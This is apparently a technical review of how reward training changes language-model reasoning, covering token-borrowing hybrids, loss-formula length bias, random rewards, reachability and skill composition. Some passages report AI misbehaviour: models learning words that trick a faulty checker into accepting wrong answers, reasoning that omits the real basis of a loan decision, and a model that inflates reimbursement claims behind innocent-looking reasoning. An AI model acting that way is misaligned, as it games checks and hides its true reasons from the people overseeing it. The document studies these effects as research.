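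To find out which differences mattered, the researchers ran both models together on the same text. When the two models had the same most likely next token, they sampled from the base model as usual. When the most likely tokens differed, they inserted the trained model's. This happened at about 4% of positions, yet accuracy rose from the base model's 10.00% to 18.44%, compared with 19.32% for the trained model. The method therefore recovered 90.5% of the gain from training, with a 95% confidence interval from 77% to 109%. On the easier MATH-500 test, it recovered between 87% and 107% of the gain for three pairs of models, including a Llama pair.

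The 4% of positions had a large effect because every later token depends on the text before it. Answers written this way averaged 6,217 tokens, almost as many as the trained model's 6,504 and nearly twice the base model's 3,248. The paper's "few decisions" are a small share of the text, but at that length they amount to about 250 tokens per answer.

The first borrowed token was always "Alright". Forcing the base model to begin with this word, with no other help, raised accuracy to 13.2%, recovering 35% of the gain. Although the word contains no reasoning, it may prompt the kind of long, exploratory solution that the base model can already write but rarely starts.

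| Method | Accuracy, one attempt | At least one of 16 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Begin with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35.0% |
| "Alright", then the base model's favourite where the models differ | 14.7% | 36.7% |
| Trained model's favourite where the models differ | 18.4% | 43.3% |
| Force "Wait" by a fixed rule | 4.5% | 20.8% |
| Force "Wait" and "Re" by fixed rules | 2.3% | 8.3% |
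| Trained model | 19.3% | 40.0% |

Borrowing the trained model's tokens after the opening added another 5.2 percentage points, more than half of the total gain. Part of this could have come from using the most probable token instead of a random draw. The third row tests this by using the base model's own most probable token at the same kind of position, which accounts for only 1.5 of the 5.2 points. The other 3.7 points depended on which token the trained model ranked highest.

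The researchers then looked at 38 correct answers to problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts. These answers contained 9,099 borrowed tokens that changed the text. About three-quarters were ordinary changes of wording, 12% were mathematical formatting, and only 2.6% were opening words, pause words or the prefix "Re", as in "Re-checking". But some of the pauses came before important checks. After one total, for example, the trained model produced "Wait", which was followed by a question about whether some cases had been counted twice.

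Inserting "Wait" by rule did not reproduce this benefit. One rule inserted it wherever the base model started a new section right after a formula, and accuracy fell to 4.5%. Forcing "Wait" whenever it was among the base model's five most likely next tokens gave 6.3% accuracy. All 282 answers with six or more insertions were wrong, although the trained model used the word nearly six times per answer. Combining forced "Wait" with an "Alright" opening reduced accuracy to 0.3%. Making "Re" more likely without forcing it produced no improvement. Because these rules ignored whether the reasoning needed checking, the results show that badly timed pauses hurt accuracy but do not rule out a benefit from well-timed ones.

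Zhang and colleagues also tested power sampling, which makes the base model's likely answers even more likely. It helped on MATH-500 but brought no consistent gain on AIME, so it was not enough on the harder problems.

Borrowing tokens also kept more of the base model's variety. With 256 attempts per problem, the combination solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model and 61.6% for the base model. Only its lead over the trained model is statistically significant. Using the trained model for 92% of whole answers and the base model for the rest gave almost the same single-attempt accuracy as the combination, but solved only 61.5% of the problems with 256 attempts. The benefit therefore came from mixing the models within an answer.

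The comparison counts attempts rather than computation, and the combination runs both models at every token. The comparison does not settle whether reward training adds new abilities, because the combined system is neither the base model nor the trained one. The researchers tested the openings and the rules for "Wait" on only one 4-billion-parameter model, whose base accuracy ranged from about 8.2% to 10.3% across runs. We also cannot add up the shares recovered by each method as if the methods worked independently.

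### Choosing when to use a strategy

If a base model can already check its work but does so at the wrong times, better timing alone should improve its accuracy. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* by adjusting the activations, or internal numerical states, of base models. They recorded the activations of reward-trained and fine-tuned models during each sentence of the models' reasoning. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that finds recurring patterns in such data, to sort the sentences into 5 to 15 types for each model.

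For each type of reasoning, the researchers trained a vector that pushed the base model towards it when added to the model's activations. They then built a hybrid in which the base model wrote the text. Wherever the base and trained models predicted different next tokens, the trained model's activations determined which vector to apply. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, inserted the trained model's tokens directly.

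In four pairs where the second model was trained with zero-RL, the hybrids recovered about 76% of the accuracy gain on three mathematics tests while steering only 5–12% of tokens. In four pairs where the second model was fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's answers, they recovered only 11% on average. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reward training mainly teaches a model when to use methods it already has, while fine-tuning on another model's answers adds new ones.

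The result for reward training is good evidence that base models can do much of the necessary reasoning when something else directs them, but weaker evidence that they lacked only timing. The researchers trained the vectors to make the base model predict the trained model's next tokens, so the vectors may carry information about what to write as well as when to write it. The low figure for fine-tuned models could also mean that a few vectors cannot reproduce those models' style of reasoning, even where the base model has the underlying ability.

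Both hybrids show that later decisions in an answer matter, but neither shows how much of the benefit comes from checking and backtracking. Gandhi and colleagues' priming experiments are stronger evidence that backtracking itself helps, though only in a game that depends on trial and error. For mathematics, Zhang and colleagues suggest a direct test, which would borrow only the trained model's reflective words, where that model would use them, and compare the result with a rule that inserts them equally often. If the borrowed words recovered most of the 5.2 points, well-timed reflection would explain most of the later gain, but if they recovered little, the gain would come mainly from ordinary choices of wording and method, which counts of reflective words don't measure.

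## Strategies that spread without raising reward

A behaviour can become more common in reward training without making correct answers more likely. In an earlier example, the word "wait" spread only because careful answers contained it more often. The formula that turns rewards into parameter changes can also spread a behaviour this way, as can chance. A strategy may also stop helping partway through training but keep appearing in the model's answers. Researchers can test for these cases by changing the formula, the rewards or the reasoning and checking whether the strategy still spreads.

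### Longer answers from the loss formula

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers grew longer throughout training, and many people took this as a sign of deeper reasoning. Liu and colleagues argue that part of the growth may come from GRPO itself. The original formula divides each answer's contribution by the number of tokens in the answer, so the weight on each token is

weight per token = advantage / number of tokens

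Suppose two wrong answers, one with 100 tokens and one with 1,000, both have an advantage of −1. Each token gets −0.01 in the short answer and −0.001 in the long one, so training discourages each token of the long answer a tenth as much. For correct answers, training favours brevity instead, because with an advantage of +1 each token gets +0.01 in the short answer and +0.001 in the long one.

This difference can make re-checks more common even if they never help. Suppose a model has made a mistake and is equally likely to state its result after 100 tokens or to write "wait" and continue to 1,000, and that the answer is wrong either way. The token that begins the final statement gets −0.01, and "wait" gets −0.001. The two tokens are alternatives at the same position, so the smaller penalty makes "wait" more likely the next time. Without the division, both tokens would get the same penalty,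 and their relative probability would not change on average.

Liu and colleagues' corrected version, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO done right"), divides by a constant instead of the answer's length, and does not divide rewards by their standard deviation. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH questions with both the original and corrected formulas. Answers grew longer under both as the reward rose, but only under the original did they keep growing once the reward had almost stopped improving. On five mathematics tests, the correction made wrong answers much shorter and left accuracy about the same. It also limited how much answers lengthened in a Llama model with extra mathematical pretraining.

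The experiment changed two parts of the formula at once, so it does not isolate the effect of dividing by length. But according to the derivation, that division alone should make wrong answers longer, and wrong answers are the ones the correction shortened. The remaining growth needs another explanation, possibly that some of the extra text does help.

Switching to another algorithm may not remove the bias. PPO's formula doesn't divide by answer length, but Liu and colleagues found that all five open-source PPO programs they examined do. They suspect that programmers carried the division over from pretraining, where it does no harm because every text sequence has the same length. Two projects that reported long reasoning emerging under PPO used such programs.

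Developers can also reward length on purpose. In the RLSP ("reinforcement learning via self-play") study (2025), researchers rewarded a model for taking extra steps, and backtracking appeared. They did not reward backtracking itself, but going back and starting again is an easy way to add steps, so this result is weak evidence that backtracking spreads because it produces correct answers. The length bias in GRPO can push a model in the same direction even when the reward depends only on the final answer.

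### Gains from random rewards

Making the rewards uninformative tests more directly whether a strategy spreads because it is useful. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO under five different rewards. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before this training.

| Reward | What earned it | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| True | The correct answer | 29.1 |
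| Majority vote | The starting model's most common answer out of 64 | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | A particular wrong answer that the starting model often gave | 24.1 |
| Random | A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Format | Any final answer in the prescribed box | 13.8 |

The gain from random rewards is surprising because a coin toss gives every strategy the same expected reward. In the one-strategy model, S1 − S0 is zero, so the average update is zero too. It makes no difference that many rewarded answers happen to be correct, because GRPO compares answers within a group. If most of the rewarded answers are correct, so are most of the penalised ones.

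Shao and colleagues traced much of the improvement to a habit they call code reasoning. Before reward training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65.0% of its answers, although it could not run the code and had to make up the output. Its answers were right 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%.

This change can explain only part of the gain. If answers with and without code had each kept their original accuracy, the increase in code would have raised overall accuracy from 49.4% to about 59%, less than half of the improvement. Shao and colleagues suggest that other habits, such as repeating text less, also changed.

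With true rewards, the model used code more often at first, then less often as it got better at reasoning in ordinary language. At the start of training, 325 of 500 answers contained code. After 150 steps, 237 did with true rewards and 410 did with random rewards. Accuracy was 78.2% with true rewards and 65.0% with random rewards. A researcher who saw only the random-reward run might have concluded that code was spreading because it earned reward.

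The researchers also tested the effect of code reasoning directly. When they made Qwen2.5-Math-7B, before reward training, begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python", its accuracy rose from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same sentence lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%. In another test, they gave rewards only to answers that contained no Python. The format reward then stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but the incorrect reward still raised its MATH-500 score as much as before. Code reasoning therefore caused some of this model's improvement, but not all of it.

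Llama and OLMo 2 models gained little or nothing from random rewards, and some got worse. Shao and colleagues recommend testing new training methods on several model families, because Qwen models improve under almost any reward.

The size of the gain depends partly on the prompt used to measure the starting model, as with the zero-RL runs without "wait". In Liu and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 50.6% with Qwen's standard prompt and 69.0% with the question alone. In *Spurious Rewards*, random rewards brought the model to 70.8%, about what it could already do with a better prompt, and true rewards brought it to 78.5%. The two teams' test set-ups differ, so the comparison is approximate. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, who discuss *Spurious Rewards* as a case, argue that reward training should at least beat changing the prompt before anyone credits it with better reasoning.

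### Clipping, contamination and model strength

One proposed explanation for the remaining gain is GRPO's clipping rule, which removes the incentive to raise a token's probability by more than a set fraction in one round of training. If the fraction is 20%, a token with a probability of 50% can gain ten percentage points before the rule applies, but a token at 1% can gain only 0.2 points. Frequent habits can therefore grow more than rare ones, even when rewards are random. The first version of *Spurious Rewards* only partly explained the mechanism, but Shao and colleagues present clipping as the explanation in their 2026 revision.

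Researchers tested the effect of clipping by turning it off in three ways. Code reasoning and accuracy both rose with clipping on, but neither rose in the same way over 650 steps with it off. When the researchers repeated the unclipped training with other random seeds, some runs improved and others got worse. Clipping may make improvement more dependable, though it isn't necessary.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, calculated an upper limit on clipping's direct effect and concluded that clipping provides no useful learning signal. In their account, it makes a model more certain of the answers it already prefers, which does not by itself make those answers more accurate. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found further evidence that clipping is not the whole explanation. In one set of 30 random-reward runs, their software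 recorded no tokens beyond the clipping limits, yet five runs gained more than ten percentage points.

Another explanation is contamination, meaning that the model saw the test questions and answers during pretraining. Random updates might then make it more likely to recall them. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports signs of contamination in Qwen2.5 and uses newly generated arithmetic problems to avoid it. On these problems, true rewards produced lasting gains but random and incorrect rewards did not.

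Shao and colleagues' own results partly fit this explanation. On the 2024 AIME, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 15.3 points from true rewards and 10.2 from random ones. On the 2025 AIME, which was written after the model's training data ended, the rewards other than the true one changed the score by only −0.4 to +4.5 points.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for memorised answers inside the network. It concludes that middle layers retrieve an answer and later layers adapt to it. However, it treats questions as leaked if the model got them wrong before training and right afterwards. A model that had learned to solve those questions would produce the same pattern, so this selection cannot by itself establish that the answers were memorised.

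Contamination also cannot explain all the gains other teams have found. Chen and colleagues report that random rewards improved Llama and QwQ models as well as Qwen-Math, and Mao and colleagues found large gains on newly generated problems in some runs.

Chen and colleagues propose that the effect of random rewards depends on the starting model's strength. If a model gets two of eight answers right, coin tosses will reward three wrong answers on average, compared with one if it gets six right. Random rewards should therefore do less damage to a stronger model. This helps explain why strong models might escape harm, but it explains their improvement less well, since coin tosses also penalise many of their correct answers.

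Chance can change a model even when the average update is zero. Suppose a strategy appears in 1% of answers, and a random update is equally likely to raise or lower its log-odds by 1. Its frequency becomes about 2.7% or 0.4%, so its expected frequency rises by half, to about 1.5%, even though the update was not biased in its favour. A strategy at 99% would become slightly rarer on average for the same reason, so this effect does not select for useful strategies. Like genetic drift, it can make two runs from the same starting point end up with very different models.

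### Two models trained on the same answers

If model strength mattered only because stronger models write better answers, two models trained on the same answers should respond alike. Mao and colleagues tested this with two checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B. The earlier came from the end of pretraining, after 3,896 billion tokens, and the later had completed 5 billion tokens of mid-training.

The arithmetic word problems were generated from templates, with 800 for training and 200 for testing. Each checkpoint wrote four answers to each of 500 training questions, and the researchers assigned rewards by coin toss. They then trained each checkpoint on each set of answers, with identical rewards and no clipping. They ran each of the four combinations 16 times, with 500 updates per run.

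| Answers written by | Checkpoint trained | Accuracy before | Mean accuracy after | Best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5% | 3.1% | 9.5% |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5% | 18.0% | 80.0% |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5% | 5.4% | 14.0% |
| Later | Later | 13.5% | 27.2% | 57.0% |

Within each pair, both checkpoints trained on the same number of wrongly rewarded answers, so the difference must come from the checkpoint itself. The statistical evidence is narrower than the best runs suggest, because only one of the researchers' six planned tests remained significant after they corrected for running several. In that test, when both checkpoints trained on the earlier one's answers, the later checkpoint's accuracy rose or fell by 13.6 points on average, compared with 1.8 for the earlier one. This shows that the later checkpoint was easier to change, but it is weaker evidence that random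 rewards improved it more.

The result also depends on the scoring method. The earlier checkpoint often solved a problem and then wrote another question, and the scoring program could pick up a number from the new question. When the program ignored the new question and everything after it, the earlier checkpoint started at 41.5% and the later one at 14.5%, which reverses their order. Training then lowered the earlier checkpoint's average score and raised the later one's. Some of the apparent change in arithmetic may therefore be a change in when the model stops writing.

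### Reachability

A model's current accuracy may say little about how it will respond to training. Mao and colleagues propose a separate measure, reachability, which they define as

Reach_B(θ) = sup_A E_U[J(A_B(θ; U))]

Here θ is the starting model, B is the training budget, A is a training procedure that the researcher allows, and U is the set of random draws made during training. J is a model's performance on the task. E_U averages the trained model's performance over the random draws, and sup_A takes the highest average that any allowed procedure can achieve. Subtracting the starting performance, J(θ), gives the reachable gain.

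Reachability depends on the model, the task, the budget and the set of allowed procedures. A model might have low reachability if the researcher allows only 500 updates with final-answer rewards, but high reachability if the researcher also allows worked examples. The average result of any one allowed procedure is a lower bound on reachability, because another allowed procedure might do better.

Mao and colleagues include random rewards among their training procedures because coin tosses cannot teach the model which answers are correct. They prove that replacing the answer-checking program with any other would not change training at all. Choosing the best run afterwards does use the correct answers. A choice among eight runs provides at most three bits of information, but even one bit can be enough to distinguish an excellent model from a poor one.

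The definition averages over runs, so the mean of several runs is a better estimate than the best run. The following results for OLMo 2 7B on the arithmetic task show how much this matters:

| Starting checkpoint | Reward | Runs | Accuracy before | Mean after | Best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 billion tokens | True | 4 | 0.5% | 0.9% | 2.0% |
| 462 billion tokens | True | 4 | 3.5% | 5.3% | 8.5% |
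| 839 billion tokens | True | 4 | 3.5% | 31.1% | 55.0% |
| End of pretraining | True | 4 | 2.5% | 82.0% | 90.5% |
| End of pretraining | Random | 8 | 2.5% | 6.8% | 13.0% |
| 5 billion tokens into mid-training | Random | 8 | 13.5% | 40.3% | 77.5% |
| 50 billion tokens into mid-training | Random | 32 | 20.5% | 14.0% | 78.0% |

Two checkpoints that both had 3.5% accuracy responded very differently to training with true rewards. Mao and colleagues emphasise their best runs, in which the earlier checkpoint reached 8.5% and the later one reached 55%. The means were 5.3% and 31.1%, a smaller but still large difference. The extra pretraining between the two checkpoints had not raised the model's accuracy, but it had prepared the model to learn arithmetic from rewards.

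Mao and colleagues describe three stages based on such comparisons. In the dormant stage, neither true nor random rewards help much. In the receptive stage, only true rewards produce large gains. In the autodidactic, or self-taught, stage, random rewards can also produce large gains.

The evidence for the self-taught stage is mixed. Half of the eight runs at 5 billion tokens of mid-training ended with accuracy between 59% and 77.5%. But across twelve mid-training checkpoints, random rewards changed accuracy by an average of −11.8 to +26.8 points, depending on the checkpoint, and the average gain exceeded 10 points at only three. At 50 billion tokens, random rewards lowered accuracy on average. Three of the 32 runs gained more than 10 points, and 15 fell to 5% or below.

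The order of the first two stages is clearer, but their timing depends on the task. After 462 billion tokens, true rewards raised OLMo 2's accuracy on questions about invented people and cities to 97.5% but hardly improved its arithmetic. On Python programming, gains from true and random rewards first appeared together during mid-training. OLMo-3 7B responded to true rewards before random ones, as OLMo 2 had on arithmetic. SmolLM2-1.7B responded only to true rewards, and only at the last of the four checkpoints tested.

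Some runs improved without training on any arithmetic questions. Mao and colleagues replaced each training question with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. From a starting score of 20.5%, one of 32 runs rose to 68.5%, but the average fell to 17.5%. When the researchers also removed the instruction, every score stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The instruction seems to determine which of the model's habits the random updates change, for better or worse.

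Much of the improvement may be in how models present answers. Fifteen random-reward runs in the main experiment ended with at least 50% accuracy when the program accepted a number in any of several forms. When it required the exact layout specified in the prompt, all 15 scored below 50%, and 11 scored zero. The models were giving more correct numbers, but these results do not show that they had learned better ways to calculate. Answers were also limited to 96 tokens, which left little room for checking or backtracking.

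In another experiment, Mao and colleagues trained a mid-training checkpoint with true rewards for 50 steps and then with random rewards for 450. All five runs improved early on. Three kept a large gain, but the other two fell from 78.5% to 1.0% and from 90.5% to 3.0%. Random updates can therefore destroy a useful behaviour as well as produce one, whereas true rewards keep favouring it.

### Words that a faulty checker rewards

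A useless behaviour can also raise reward by getting the checker to accept wrong answers. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) review 58 studies of checking errors and conclude that whether a model can learn to trigger an error matters more than how often the error occurs.

In one experiment, researchers trained a model on arithmetic with a checker that accepted wrong answers containing a particular word. When the word was "python", accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a sound checker. When the checker accepted wrong answers that opened with "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. Another faulty rule accepted the wrong answers only half the time, and the model did not learn to exploit it.

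The damage depended on the extra reward the word brought multiplied by how often the model used it at the start, much as the plain-gradient rule predicts. In such cases the word spread because it raised reward, not because it helped the model find correct answers.

### Reasoning that the answer no longer needs

A strategy can also help early in training and become unnecessary later. Suppose a model at first needs to write out a calculation, then learns to do it internally. Answers now score the same with or without the written calculation, so reward neither favours nor discourages it. Researchers call the text that remains vestigial reasoning, after organs that have lost their function.

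The one-strategy model shows how such text can persist. Suppose writing out the calculation starts in 10% of answers and raises the success rate by 0.2, and that this advantage halves every ten steps as the model learns to do without it. Under the natural-gradient rule with a step size of 1, the written calculation spreads to about two-thirds of answers and stays there, although by then it contributes almost nothing. Its final frequency reflects how useful it was earlier and how quickly that advantage shrank.

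Researchers tested this idea by training a model to approve or deny loan applications. They rewarded decisions that matched a hidden rule, such as approving applicants of a particular nationality. After training, they made the model decide without writing any reasoning. Most of its decisions stayed the same, and its accuracy fell slightly. The trained model could therefore apply the rule without writing out its reasoning.

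This result does not establish that the model ever needed the reasoning. The rule was simple enough that the model may have applied it internally from the start, without using the text. To show that the model once needed the text and later stopped needing it, researchers would have to remove the reasoning at several points in training and find that accuracy depended on it early but not late. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues found that the causal importance of reasoning dropped on many tasks, which fits this pattern, although text that only checks an answer would produce it too.

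The loan experiments also show how reward can favour reasoning that leaves out the real basis for a decision. If the hidden rule is to approve applicants with a positive net income, a model that mentions income usually decides correctly, so training reinforces the mention. If the rule is to approve only those with a negative net income, a model that mentions income usually draws the sensible but wrong conclusion, so training favours explanations that do not mention income, even though income determines the reward.

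Another researcher rewarded a model for claiming more money in reimbursements and penalised it for writing plans to lie. The model learned to inflate its claims after innocent-looking reasoning. Deleting the reasoning did not stop the inflated claims. Part of the reward here depended on the text, so training directly favoured harmless wording.

Critics expect training to remove most useless text when the reward depends only on the outcome, and point out that some of the best-known examples of such text involved rewards for the reasoning itself. A small length penalty would test this, because useless text would then lower the reward. If the text disappears and accuracy stays the same, the model did not need it. But the penalty would also reward compressed wording, which could make the remaining reasoning harder to read.

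### Testing the claim that a strategy spread because it raised reward

Four checks would separate selection for a strategy from the alternatives. They work best together, because a strategy can pass one and fail another.

1. **Measure the strategy in the starting model.** Researchers should sample the model with the same prompt and length limit as in training, and count actual re-checks or changes of method as well as words such as "wait". A rise from 30% to 40% needs a different explanation from a rise from nearly zero.

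2. **Compare true rewards with random ones.** Both kinds of training need several runs, and the comparison should use averages. Suppose re-checks rise from 10% to 40% of answers under true rewards and from 10% to 25% under random ones. Influences that have nothing to do with correctness could then account for about half of the rise. If the strategy spreads only under true rewards, it may still be accompanying something else that helps.

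3. **Repeat the training with an unbiased loss.** The new formula should not divide by each answer's length, and nothing else should change. If long answers and re-checks become much less common while accuracy stays the same, the old formula was probably producing many of them. Researchers should also look for wrong answers that the checker accepts.

4. **Remove the strategy and measure the reward.** Researchers can stop a model just before a re-check, prevent it from re-checking, and let it finish with the same number of tokens available. Doing this at several points in training shows whether the strategy helped while it was spreading. A test on the finished model alone could miss a strategy that helped earlier, or credit one that became useful only after it was already common.

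## Whether reward training can add abilities the starting model lacked

A model that checks its work more often after reward training may only be making better use of an ability it already had. Arguments about whether this training adds new abilities often confuse three claims:

- Sharpening is making a known solution more reliable. A model that gets 17 × 24 right in one attempt out of ten might come to get it right in nine.
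- Composition is learning to combine known skills. A model that can multiply and can convert units might learn to solve problems that need both, which it used to fail.
- Creation is learning a skill from nothing. A model that had never seen multiplication would have to discover it from rewards alone.

OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents started with random parameters and learned to use tools, so reward can create skills in a simple game. For language models, researchers broadly agree that reward training makes existing abilities more reliable, but they disagree about whether it teaches models to combine those abilities into new ones. They have little evidence that it creates entirely new abilities.

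### Base models with hundreds of attempts

The best-known evidence that reward training only sharpens abilities the starting model already had comes from Yue and colleagues. They compared reward-trained models with their starting models on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The reward-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the starting models caught up and usually overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics test, a starting model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its reward-trained version when both had 128 attempts.

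The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves with GRPO and followed both measures on competition mathematics:

| Training steps | Practice problems, 1 attempt | Practice problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

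Most of the gain in single-attempt accuracy on new problems came in the first 150 steps, while pass@256 barely changed. Another 300 steps raised single-attempt accuracy by about 3 points and lowered pass@256 by more than 4. The choice of algorithm made little difference. Six algorithms gave a pass@256 between 67.0% and 69.7% on the new problems, close to the base model's 69.1%. In the earlier experiment with borrowed tokens, the base and trained models also scored almost the same with 256 attempts.

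The trained models rarely solved problems that the starting models could not. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. A reward-trained version solved 19, all among those 23. In a sample of programming problems, a reward-trained model solved 20, and its starting model also solved 19 of them.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar pattern on easier problems. It examines 29 grade-school problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong when it always chose the most probable token, but got right after reward training. When the researchers sampled 64 answers to each problem from the base model, it solved all 29. A single sampled answer was right 23.5% of the time.

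Yue and colleagues also tested whether the reasoning itself was new by measuring the probability that the base model assigned to the trained model's answers. They concluded that the base model would have been likely to write them. But the test covered only two problems, and its measure averages over all the tokens in an answer. In a 1,000-token answer, one decisive token with a probability of one in a million lowers the average log probability by only 0.014. An answer can therefore look ordinary on this measure even if the base model would almost never write it.

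By contrast, a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B fine-tuned on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, solved more problems than the base model however many attempts the models were given. Yue and colleagues conclude that such examples can add new ways of reasoning, while current reward training is limited to those the base model already has. They leave open whether much larger runs of reward training would change this.

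### What pass@k leaves out

Lucky guesses can raise a model's pass@k. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that guessed at random would have about a 64% chance of hitting the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems with a success rate below 5%. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, after the researchers removed problems that a model could sometimes guess without reasoning, the base model had at least one sound solution to five of six problems, and the trained model to four of six. Guessing therefore doesn't explain the main result, though the AIME samples are very small. Results were similar on programming problems, where tests are harder to pass by luck.

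Pass@k also doesn't measure how many attempts a model needs for each success. Suppose training raises the success rate on a problem from 2% to 60%. With 256 attempts, both models solve it more than 99% of the time, but the starting model needs 50 attempts on average for each success, while the trained model needs fewer than two.

A model's pass@k can fall even if the model improves at some problems. In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) attribute the fall to a widening gap between problems the model becomes more likely to solve and problems it becomes less likely to solve. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving each of two problems. Across both, its pass@1 is 5% and its pass@256 is almost 100%. If training raises one chance to 100% and lowers the other to 0.01%, pass@1 rises to 50% and pass@256 falls to about 51%.

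Finally, a test cannot reveal new abilities if the base model already solves nearly every problem in it. Qwen2.5-7B solved 96.2% of MATH-500 with 256 attempts per problem before any reward training, which left less than four points to gain.

### Training on combined skills

Researchers looking for new abilities therefore use problems that the starting model almost never solves. ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning, 2025) trained a model with rewards for longer than usual. According to *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), this extended what the model could solve on puzzles with two-dimensional shapes made of letters, where the starting model did poorly. *RL Grokking Recipe* also reports that reward training in several stages brought a model to a perfect score on one family of problems designed to require unfamiliar strategies.

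In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested composition with functions that transform strings of letters. If f doubled a string and g reversed it, g(f(ab)) would be "baba". The researchers first taught a model the separate functions through next-token prediction, then rewarded it for correct answers to problems that combined them. The model learned to solve new combinations, including combinations of more functions than it had practised. The skill also carried over to a different task, as long as the model already knew that task's separate operations.

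The improvement depended on both the training tasks and the use of reward. When Yuan and colleagues rewarded the model only on separate functions, it became very good at those but did not learn to combine them. Next-token training on the same data as the successful reward training did not produce the same results. The researchers argue that the pessimistic findings about pass@k hold only for tasks that the base model already does well.

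Other experiments also show that training on separate skills is often not enough for a model to combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained with rewards on two mathematical skills separately often scored above 69% on each, but in almost all cases failed on problems that needed both. Their accuracy on problems that needed a new kind of strategy mostly stayed near zero. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, but training on the separate skills improves performance on combined tasks less reliably.

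Reward training on combined problems does not always teach a model to solve them. *Select and Improve* (2026) used problems that chain several calculations together, each in a finite number system. Reward training on chains of three to five calculations brought large gains if the model had first been fine-tuned on two-part chains, but none if it had learned only the separate calculations. The paper acknowledges that this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result. The length of the chains may explain the difference. A model may complete a few short combinations by chance, which reward can then reinforce, but never complete a chain of three.

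Longer combinations of problems become easier after practice on shorter ones. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of ordinary problems so that the second needed the answer to the first. On chains of three problems, a 4-billion-parameter model reached 69.4% accuracy after reward training on these pairs, compared with 40.3% after reward training on the original problems. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the figures were 78.4% and 58.5%. Because these are average accuracies, they do not show that the models were unable to solve the chains before.

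Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) studied which combinations of skills models learn in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* They drew each solution to a Countdown puzzle as a tree, with every calculation branching into the smaller ones it depends on. After reward training, models solved puzzles with more numbers than those in training, and puzzles whose solution trees had new shapes. The models mastered balanced trees earlier than long, lopsided ones, and some lopsided shapes remained difficult.

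In most of these experiments, nobody knows everything the model saw in pretraining. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* avoids this problem by training a model from scratch on simple rules for rewriting symbols. After the researchers rewarded it for correct final answers, the model solved new problems that the pretrained version rarely solved even with many more attempts. Fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers helped only at first. This is good evidence that reward training can teach a model to combine rules, although the model had learned all the rules beforehand.

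### Long problems and reliable steps

Better performance on individual steps can sometimes make a long problem solvable. If a problem takes N steps, and each succeeds independently with probability p, the whole solution succeeds with probability p^N. For a ten-step problem, raising p from 80% to 95% raises the chance of a correct solution from about 11% to about 60%.

| Success rate per step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
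|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 11% | 1% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

Wang, Li and colleagues tested this idea with four invented algebraic systems, so that the models could not have memorised the answers. In one system, a state consists of three letters, and combining two states adds the letters' positions in the alphabet, counting A as zero and returning to A after Z. For example, combining ACZ with BBC gives BDB. They trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with GRPO on 12,800 problems with one operation each, and tested them on 800 problems with two to five operations.

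A starting model had failed some of the longer problems in all 128 attempts. After training, the models solved 22.6% of these problems at least one time in eight, and their average success rate on the ones they solved that often was about 60%. The success rate on a whole problem closely followed the product of the success rates on its steps, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96.

Wang, Li and colleagues call this a new capability, which describes the change at the level of the whole problem. The same change is also sharpening at the level of individual steps, because training improved steps that the models could already carry out.

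The result seems to conflict with those of Yuan and colleagues and *OMEGA*, in which practice on separate skills did not carry over to combinations of them. The tasks may explain the difference. A long problem in one of the invented systems repeats a single operation, which the models may already have known how to do, whereas combining different functions or mathematical methods also requires a model to work out how they fit together.

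During this training, the Llama and Gemma models lost accuracy on some single operations they had already mastered, while the Qwen models mostly kept theirs. The training objective is an average over problems, so a large gain on weak skills can outweigh a loss on strong ones.

### How much prior exposure a skill needs

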